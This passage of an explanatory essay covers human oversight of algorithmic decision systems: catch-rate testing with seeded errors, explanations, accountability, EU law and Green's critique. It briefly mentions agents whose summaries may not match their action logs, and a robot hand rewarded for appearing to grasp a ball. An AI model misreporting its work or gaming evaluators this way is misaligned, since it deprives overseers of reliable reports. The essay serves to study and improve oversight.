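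A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes such a belief, which is about when the AI is wrong rather than how it works, as a function m(x). The function is true for each case x that the person trusts the AI to get right and false for the others.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) looks more directly at people's theories about a system's rules. The researchers planted faults in AIs that controlled the player's troops in a combat game. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. People who understood their AI better were better at choosing when to use it. They could also work around the fault, for instance by drawing enemies out of that corner before switching the AI on. But people who work out such a rule may also be better players, which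 could account for some of their success.

People also have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is, which is simpler than judging how it works. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) quotes three principles, from work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. They should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, "accurately evaluate their own and the algorithm's performance", and use the algorithm without racial or other bias. The second principle matters most here, because an overseer who misjudges either her own accuracy or the algorithm's won't know when to prefer her own view.

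Experiments suggest that overseers often fail to catch errors. Walter (2023) cites studies from many settings in which people misjudged an algorithm's quality and were poor at deciding when to correct it, and argues that employers should use human monitors only where they have proved effective. In an online experiment by Biermann and others, participants could neither identify incorrect recommendations nor improve them. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2019 work as evidence that overseers can add errors and biases of their own. These results don't show that a mistaken idea of the system's structure causes overseers to miss errors.

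Field evidence is harder to collect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang have studied overrides by bail judges, whose individual records are hard to score because nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. This selective feedback can make a judge's decisions to release look worse than her decisions to detain, because only releases can visibly go wrong. Researchers can partly get around the problem where similar cases go to different judges more or less at random, since a lenient judge's releases give some idea of what a strict judge's detainees would have done.

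*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. This design can show whether the information changed the judge's decisions, but not what the judge believed about how the scores worked or whether a particular belief led to a particular mistake.

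The causal link is therefore best established for beliefs about where a system fails. For structural errors, it is a reasonable inference, because people with wrong theories mispredict particular outputs, and someone who expected an output has little reason to question it when it is wrong. There is also evidence that the link can be weak. Allegheny's screeners had several mistaken beliefs about their tool, yet De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they often resisted scores that were too low. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

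A direct and fairly inexpensive test would have two groups learn the household system from cases, without being told its rule. In the first group's cases, larger families would have more adults, as usual. In the second group's cases, the numbers of adults and children would be unrelated, so people could see that children lower the score. Both groups would then check the same outputs, including a score of 3.4 for a family with one adult and five children, which should be −3. If the first group approved the 3.4 much more often than the second, and both did equally well on errors that don't depend on the rule, the theory would probably be the cause.

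### Seeding errors in live work

Auditors can run most of these tests on copies of past cases, without affecting real decisions. But overseers may try harder in a test than in routine work, so an auditor may want to plant errors in live cases.

The main danger is that a seeded error reaches a real person. In the claims example, overseers missed 35 of the 50 seeded errors, and each could have become a wrongly refused payment. The safest method is to use invented claimants, or copies of closed cases, that the payment system can't act on. The software should block every seeded case from leaving the review queue, whatever the overseer decides, and someone other than the auditor should check the block before the test starts. The auditor should never alter the output for a live case and rely on an overseer to correct it, because the auditor doesn't yet know whether she will.

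Some work is unsuitable for live tests even with these precautions. A false warning in a cockpit or an intensive care unit could draw attention away from a real emergency. Sarter and Woods tested pilots in a simulator, where a mistake harmed nobody.

Seeded errors can do less obvious damage as well:

- **Delay:** if each review takes three minutes, 50 extra cases take two and a half hours, and real claimants wait longer unless the employer provides extra staff time.
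- **False lessons:** if the auditor seeds mainly small claims and never says so, overseers may conclude that the system is worse at small claims than it is.
- **Contaminated records:** if the vendor uses overrides to retrain the system, corrections to invented cases could change how it treats real ones. The auditor should remove them from the data, and from the overseers' performance figures.

Telling overseers about the tests is partly a practical matter. If they discover a secret test, they may treat every odd output as a trap, or stop reporting odd outputs because they assume somebody planted them. The employer can tell them in advance that seeded errors will appear from time to time, without saying when, and reveal each one soon after the decision. The announcement may make overseers more careful for a while, so the first few weeks' results will probably overstate how well they usually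 catch errors. Seeding a few errors at a steady rate is likely to measure their usual performance more accurately than seeding many in one week.

Managers seldom have enough data to rank individual overseers by their catch rates; pooled results are more reliable. If ten overseers get five seeded errors each and all have a true catch rate of 30%, one or two will probably catch none and one or two will catch three or more, by luck alone.

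The auditor also has to decide in advance what to do about real errors that turn up. If experts find that the team has been wrongly refusing small claims, the employer should reopen those cases, even if this spoils the rest of the test.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, acknowledge that testing people this way is expensive because it takes staff who know how to run experiments. The results also may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. A checklist is much cheaper, and can confirm that an overseer has had training and has a stop button. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt. But a checklist may raise no doubts about overseers who confidently hold a wrong theory, so they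 would not be tested. Even a small test, with perhaps 20 seeded errors of the kinds their theory rules out, would be a useful check on a team that has passed everything else.

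## Choosing repairs that improve oversight

Showing overseers how a system works, the obvious repair for a wrong theory, can make their oversight worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found in four experiments with 3,800 people that seeing a model's formula can help people predict its output but make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

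Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula. The simpler of the model's two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The two versions were about equally accurate, and people who saw a formula got the same predictions as people who didn't.

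Those who saw the simpler formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model made no allowance for this odd layout, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its estimate. But people who could see a formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

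This result doesn't fit well with the idea that wrong theories cause overseers to miss errors. The people who couldn't see a formula made better corrections, even though they seem to have had a worse theory, wrongly assuming that the model would allow for the layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew attention away from the flat, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

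The formula also did no measurable harm in the third experiment, where people priced every flat themselves before they heard about the model. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so specialists might respond differently. The researchers also knew which flats to flag, but an employer would need a way to find unusual cases, such as a second model trained to detect them. Warnings about unusual cases also wouldn't help with errors in cases that look ordinary.

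### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also raise trust even if it contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a diet app. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". People trusted the app about equally with real and empty explanations, and less with none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did.

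The groups were tiny, and a gap as large as zero versus four out of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may be what persuaded people. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, because the mother wanted to avoid it only if doing so didn't affect her diet too much.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Poor explanations may therefore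 raise or lower trust, and neither change helps an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones. An auditor can do this with seeded errors. If overseers catch as many errors with empty explanations as with real ones, the content of the real ones isn't helping them catch errors.

### Teaching overseers where the system fails

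An explanation is most likely to correct a belief if it addresses that belief and the overseer can check it. A list of inputs wouldn't change the household worker's theory, since she already knows that the system counts children. Her trainer should tell her that each extra child lowers the score when the number of adults stays the same, and show her that two adults with one child score 3 and two adults with four children score 0. Simple systems are easier to explain this way. In the first two flat-price experiments, people who saw the formula with eight inputs did worst, both at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary flats.

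She also needs to learn what the system's mistakes look like. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread that evidence. If their employer just told them to check more, they might run more generic checks.

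Training could instead start from a real failure. For the online shop that wrongly applied its $50 threshold after discounts, the trainer would show developers the faulty code and ask them to invent an order that reveals the fault, such as a $60 order with a $15 voucher. The test afterwards should use different defects, because developers who remember the voucher problem may not have learned to find others.

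The evidence that training raises catch rates is thin. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) cites research by Banker and Khetani in which people followed an algorithm's recommendations even when they were inferior, but became less susceptible after being educated. This is encouraging, but the research concerned purchases rather than oversight. An employer should therefore test its own training by comparing trained overseers with colleagues who are still waiting for it. If training raises the catch rate from 30% to 50%, each group needs to see about 90 seeded errors for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

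Three other repairs follow from the way wrong theories form, though the evidence for them is also indirect:

- **Letting overseers vary inputs:** Allegheny's screeners learned most by rerunning the tool with one thing changed. A practice copy with invented cases would let overseers do this without touching real records.
- **Returning outcomes:** to counter selective feedback, the employer should investigate a random sample of the outputs that overseers approved, and show them each result beside their original decision.
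- **Announcing changes:** a notice should give the date and a familiar example. If the vendor of the household system halves the weight on adults, the notice could say that a household with four adults and five children used to score 3 and now scores −1.

### Making people think before they agree

When overseers know enough to catch an error but don't stop to think, the employer can build a pause into the work. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people reason before they accept an AI's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues describe two examples. In one, the overseer records her decision before she sees the system's. In the other, she chooses whether and when to see the system's output.

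Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most, so the overseers who most need help may benefit least.

Recording decisions also takes time. At 30 seconds each, recording 200 decisions adds an hour and 40 minutes to the day. Recording only 20 adds ten minutes, but someone then has to choose which 20. If overseers choose, they will probably pick the cases where their theory already predicts errors.

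Forcing an overseer to write down her own answer before she sees the system's output can't supply knowledge she lacks. The household worker will write down 3.4 for one adult and five children. If a bug then makes the system produce the same wrong figure, she will be more confident in it than if she had written nothing.

### Accountability for checking

Le and Kunz ran six experiments, with 1,370 participants, on what happens when people aren't held accountable for checking an AI's work. In the first, people reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong. One said the shop was open all day, every day, and the other offered free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. Some participants read that they had to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review it.

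People who felt less accountable were more complacent, meaning more inclined to neglect checking. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong post by 1.6 to 1.75, but had no clear effect on accepting correct posts. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 160 retail workers. In another experiment, about a refund request, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complex and people also had other urgent work. In the last experiment, complacent people were less prone to accept errors when they were accountable for results than when they were accountable for following a procedure.

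The effects are smaller and less certain than this may suggest. The analyses rely on how accountable people said they felt, and part of the link could exist because careful people both feel accountable and check more. The instructions in the first experiment raised that feeling by only 0.44 points. By the researchers' estimates, the resulting change in complacency would lower the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 7%. In an experiment about a car dealer's email, the instructions raised the feeling by 2.76 points, which works out to about 24% lower odds.

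Scrutiny can also do harm if it focuses on the wrong thing. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. When they knew that a personnel specialist would see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it about 26% of the time instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell, even though the specialist could also see how accurate they were. Managers should therefore judge overseers by whether they found the errors in a checked sample, not by how often they agree with the system.

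Overseers also need to know that disagreeing is safe. An employer can leave overrides out of performance scores and have someone other than the line manager review them. It can also ask for written reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that disagreeing no longer takes more work than agreeing. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit when its output is approved. These steps are sensible given the fears of Allegheny's screeners, but those fears don't show how many more errors overseers would catch.

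### Three months with a better interface

Oversight can also get worse because the work is dull and seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

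In the ninth week the researchers made six changes, guided by the design considerations that Faas and colleagues had developed from their workshops with exam graders. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and message students. They also received comments on their own feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what tutors had written so far.

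Tutors most valued the filter and the sharing. Seven of the eight rated their mastery of the task higher than before, and the eighth's rating didn't change. But the tutors still didn't know whether most of their comments mattered, and the researchers argue that no interface can fix this unless comments regularly lead to changes tutors can see.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show tutors that they disagree, but the university has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until it does, an auditor can't count the errors the tutors missed.

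The study measured how tutors experienced the work over about three weeks with the new interface, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. The popular filter could make them miss more. A tutor who believes that mistakes happen in long conversations can now read only long ones, and would then never see evidence against her belief. A simple safeguard is to pick one of her five weekly conversations at random. Over twelve weeks, the eight tutors would then read 96 random conversations. If 5% of conversations contained a kind of mistake that nobody expected, the tutors would have a more than 99% chance of reading at least one of them, although they would still have to recognise the mistake.

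### Monitoring the people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to detect when oversight of software agents is weakening. An employer could track whether reviews get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex, whether disagreement declines over a long session, and whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It could also plant known errors and, when an overseer misses one, offer a break, a different task or more training.

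Planted errors are the most direct of these measures, but a single miss is a poor reason to act. An overseer who catches 90% of errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one of the next ten. The other signals are easy to fake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). If managers count requests for information, overseers can open the details without reading them. Managers could also reuse the data to judge performance, giving overseers another score to worry about.

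Some of their other proposals depend less on people staying alert. The employer can limit what an agent may do without approval, and compare the agent's summary of its work with its action log. That comparison would help developers who assume that an agent's plan shows what it did.

### Allowing for what overseers wrongly believe

Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train AI systems, so an overseer's mistaken belief can become part of the next version. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the developer work out what the overseer believed and interpret her feedback accordingly, instead of correcting the belief.

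In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators judged it from video, and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluator thought she saw a grasp, he can reward grasping instead.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball". In simplified notation, the true worth of a behaviour ξ and the evaluator's feedback on what she observed, o, are

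G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

with each sum running over all features ω. R(ω) is how much she values a feature, λ is how far the behaviour really has it, and ε is how far she believes it does. The developer sees F and wants to learn R, so he needs to know ε.

Suppose she gives 10 points to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and 4 to another in which she believes it grasped the ball and knocked over a glass. The developer can infer that a grasp is worth 10 to her and knocking over a glass is worth −6. If the hand in the first video was really just in front of the ball, that behaviour is worth 0. If she had rated only the second video, he couldn't have separated the two values, since 5 and −1 would fit as well as 10 and −6. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about what she observes vary enough to cover the possible combinations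 of features.

The work is theoretical, and its main difficulty is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model these beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one could, and suggest building it from a large AI model. The method also doesn't help people already harmed by a wrongly approved output.

An employer can use a simpler version of the idea now by giving less weight to approvals where it knows overseers have a blind spot. In the insurance example, overseers caught 65% of errors in large claims, with a false alarm rate of 12%, and 7% of errors in small claims, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If 5% of all decisions are wrong, an approved decision on a large claim has about a 2% chance of being wrong. For a small claim the chance is still 4.7%, so approval is almost no evidence that the decision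 is right.

### What to disclose and what to keep back

An overseer who knows how a system works may also know how to manipulate it. Suppose a loan system approves applicants with 50 points or more and gives three points for a permanent job. A loan officer whose applicant has 48 points could get the loan approved by recording a temporary job as permanent. If the bank keeps the rules secret, she can still guess at them, as Allegheny's screeners did when the county withheld the model's weights. If she guesses wrong, she might falsify an entry that doesn't affect the score, which would damage the record without helping the applicant.

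The risk depends largely on who controls the input. Telling the officer that the system uses court records does little harm if she can't edit them. The risk also depends on what she would gain by changing an entry. TalentFinder's freelancers wanted higher scores for themselves, but an overseer may alter an entry because she thinks the output is wrong and an override would count against her. She loses that reason if overrides don't count against her. An officer who earns commission on each loan would still have a reason to alter entries, so the bank should have somebody else do the checking.

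Employers have options between full disclosure and secrecy.

| What the employer discloses | Which mistakes it can correct | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs the system uses and which it ignores | Thinking it uses records that it no longer uses | Guess which entries to change |
| Whether each input raises or lowers the output, and known failures | Getting the direction of an effect wrong, or checking the wrong cases | Know which way to change an entry, but not by how much |
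| A practice copy with invented cases | Misunderstanding how inputs combine | Work out the weights by trial and error |
| Exact weights and cut-offs | Most remaining mistakes about the rules | Calculate the smallest change that gives the result she wants |

Most overseers need at least the first two. Overseers learn more from a practice copy, but the loan officer could learn from a single rerun that a permanent job adds three points. A bank that offers a practice copy should log every change to a real entry and compare a sample of those changes with the original documents. These checks would also catch manipulation based on guesswork, which secrecy doesn't prevent.

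A platform that scores workers can disclose the criteria that reward good work while withholding the signals it uses to detect fraud. It can also tell a freelancer which project lowered her score, and why, without publishing the formula. She would then have less need for superstition and could challenge a mistake.

### When to change the system instead

Changing what the worker knows or does won't be enough if the system acts before anyone can respond or produces far more than people can read. It also won't be enough if nothing on the screen or in the file would reveal an error. In that case, the employer has to add the missing information or check the output in another way.

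A more accurate system can make the last problem worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half. The general relation is

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If a system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, and overseers catch 50% of the errors, 10 errors get through. With 3,000 outputs, an error rate of 1% and the same catch rate, 15 get through. To get back to 10, overseers would have to catch two thirds of the errors with a third of the time per output. Inspectors are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate.

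One alternative is a simpler system. The flat-price model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as the one with eight, and people could predict its outputs far better. Where simplifying would reduce accuracy too much, software can check things that need no judgement, such as whether a payment exceeds the amount claimed, and specialists can examine a random sample of the rest. An organisation might also use a second AI as a checker. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that somebody must then verify the checker, and the chain always ends with a person of limited capacity. But that person needn't recheck every output, and can estimate what share of errors the checker catches by planting some. This works only if the planted errors are realistic and the two AIs don't share weaknesses.

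The organisation can also use the system for fewer kinds of case. If overseers catch most errors in large claims but few in small ones, people could decide the small ones without the system until a retest shows improvement. The organisation should withdraw the system if the errors that get through do more harm than the previous way of working did, and no affordable check would change that. The organisation, or an institution that supervises it, should make this decision, because an overseer who checks one case at a time can't see the total harm.

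### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Sign | Repair | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about how the system works | She mispredicts diagnostic cases and misses errors that her theory rules out | Correct that belief, teach failure cases, provide a practice copy | Good that a simple formula improves prediction; thin that training improves catch rates |
| Overlooking unusual details | She predicts the system well but misses errors in odd cases | Warn her about unusual cases; ask for her own estimate first | Good for warnings, from a randomised experiment on one task; suggestive for estimating first |
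| Agreeing without thinking | She catches more errors after a general warning | Cognitive forcing on selected cases | Moderate: it reduces overreliance, but people like it less |
| No accountability for checking | She approves errors when busy, and nobody reviews approvals | Review a sample of approvals and judge results | Moderate for complacency; weak for errors caught |
| Fear of disagreeing | She identifies more errors in confidence than she overrides | Protect overrides and keep them out of her score | Indirect: fieldwork, but no measured gain in errors caught |
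| Missing or one-sided feedback | She knows the outcomes only of cases she stopped | Return results from a random sample of approvals | Strong in theory; little direct testing |
| Unannounced changes | Her predictions get worse after an update | Give dates and before-and-after examples | Strong in theory; little direct testing |
| Dull work or no shared standard | Overseers lose interest or contradict each other | Set a standard, show the effects of feedback, let colleagues share cases | Weak: eight tutors, with no count of errors |
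| Missing information or too many outputs | Experts miss the errors too, or nobody has time to look | Add information, simplify, check by other means, narrow or withdraw the system | Strong that the overseer alone can't fix it; the best alternative depends on the system |

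## What the law asks, and how false assurance arises

An organisation in the European Union can follow much of the wording of the law on human oversight without knowing what share of errors its overseers catch. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed on what overseers should understand, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and every member state should by now have made a directive on platform work part of its law.

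### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text with the 2026 amendments, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and deal with unexpected behaviour
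- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

An overseer with a wrong theory may fail at the first and third of these. But the supplier only has to enable understanding, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers have understood. Suppose the manual for the household system states that each extra child lowers the score, but the worker skims it and goes on believing the opposite. The supplier could argue that it had met its duty, and the worker would still approve a score of 3.4 that should be −3.

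Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The household worker arguably isn't competent, but her employer won't find that out unless it tests her. The provision doesn't say how to prove competence, and a training certificate shows only that she took the course. Langer and colleagues point out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight.

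The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn overseers about the bias but can't reduce their caseloads.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt police and border authorities. The second person helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. Two overseers who each catch 30% of errors will together catch 51% if they err independently, but only 30% if they share a theory and miss the same errors.

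According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Lawmakers postponed these rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems that meet the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so much may depend on whether the missing standards require tests of overseers.

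The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, but now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy.

### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right doesn't apply if a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to claim that someone did. European guidelines therefore require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

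The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests how to tell the difference. Its questions for overseers include how the output changes when certain inputs change, which inputs matter most, how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and whether they can recognise an output that is probably wrong. An overseer who can answer all of these correctly has most of the knowledge her job requires.

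The draft also suggests testing overseers by planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". It suggests counting how often they reject outputs, but only as a starting point for further investigation. The draft stresses that it isn't a checklist. The authority published the final version in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

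Courts and regulators can examine a claim that a person was involved. In its 2023 rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human review they claimed insufficient. The Dutch draft cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct overseers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

In August 2025 a Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the country's tax administration, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to ensure that selecting a taxpayer as a risk has significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. According to the Belastingdienst's response, the regulator was concerned that such intervention didn't always take place, or that the administration couldn't yet demonstrate it. So even an organisation whose overseers do good work can get into difficulty with its regulator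 if it has no evidence of what they do.

### Rights for platform workers

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Articles 10 and 11 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive cover human oversight and human review of the systems that manage these workers. According to the Commission's summary of the new rights, reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026), workers can get information about automated systems, have a person review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

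A right to review does little good if the reviewer misunderstands the system, and most platform workers may have to wait for these rights anyway. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four states missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws. About half of the others were still debating theirs.

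### Assumptions that fail in practice

Rules like these can work only if people can do what the rules require. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, challenges a dozen common assumptions about human oversight. These include the beliefs that overseers have real authority, know what to do, and can make up for a system's defects. The paper doesn't interpret the law, but its cases show how an organisation can appoint overseers and still have little oversight.

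From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt system sent to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many processed them without a proper review because management set targets for volume.

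The EDPS says that staff in the Australian case understood the system well enough to override it, so better training in how it works would not have solved the problem. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow an AI's recommendations when it was designed to be fair than when it wasn't. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

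When overseers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the decisions are automated and to apply effective oversight. It suggests that auditors check how often overseers agree with the system. An audit in Spain found that police officers followed 95% of the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but like an override rate, it doesn't show how many errors the officers caught.

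### Green's case against relying on overseers

The EDPS wants to improve human oversight, whereas Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop relying on it as protection against harmful algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about criminal justice risk scores and Allegheny's screening tool. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

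Green's first criticism is that evidence doesn't support these policies. An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

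None of the documents that ask for meaningful involvement define it precisely, but Green finds that they share three elements: overseers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green objects that most overseers in high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

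The second flaw is that these policies make bad algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may change one, the judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate.

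Allegheny County's human services department made a similar argument in 2019, saying the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues' later findings support this claim only in part, because staff were better at resisting scores that were too low than those that were too high.

Green would replace this kind of reassurance with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, a government agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. It must show that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, since some decisions need too much individual judgement for an algorithm. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must have experimental evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing members of the public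 first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would do the job. The agency must also plan to monitor oversight after launch.

In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The starting assumption is that oversight doesn't work, and the agency has to prove otherwise.

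### What defenders of oversight can answer

The legal scholar Johann Laux also starts from distrust, but uses it to design better oversight. The EDPS summarises six principles that Laux proposed in 2023. Organisations should justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, and keep each body's powers narrow. People must be able to challenge the results in court, and organisations should publish how oversight works, including the results of tests. Green and Laux agree on justification and testing, but Laux gives overseers a larger role, without assuming they are competent or impartial.

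Crootof, Kaminski and Price also defend a role for people, but they warn, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that a combined system can "foster the worst of both worlds", for instance when people slow the algorithm down and add their own biases. On this view, oversight can be worthwhile if an organisation designs the overseer's job properly, so failures of badly designed oversight don't show that all oversight must fail.

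Green says that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do. This objection is strong when the overseer has only the same information as the system. It is weaker when she knows something more, like the Allegheny screener who knew that a child's father was in jail. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late and a reviewer who sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The reviewer can correct the flag without being better than the algorithm at predicting performance.

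People may also want a human being to hear their case, even if that doesn't reduce errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that human discretion may protect dignity. Protecting dignity is a good reason to involve a person, but an organisation that relies on this reason shouldn't also claim that the person makes the system accurate.

Green admits that better methods could improve oversight, and mentions cognitive forcing as a promising one. But even perfect oversight wouldn't justify an algorithm that violates people's rights when it works as intended. Green also doesn't propose running algorithms without human oversight. An overseer who catches 30% of errors may still be worth having, as long as nobody decides to use the system on the assumption that she catches 90%.

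### What a wrong catch rate costs

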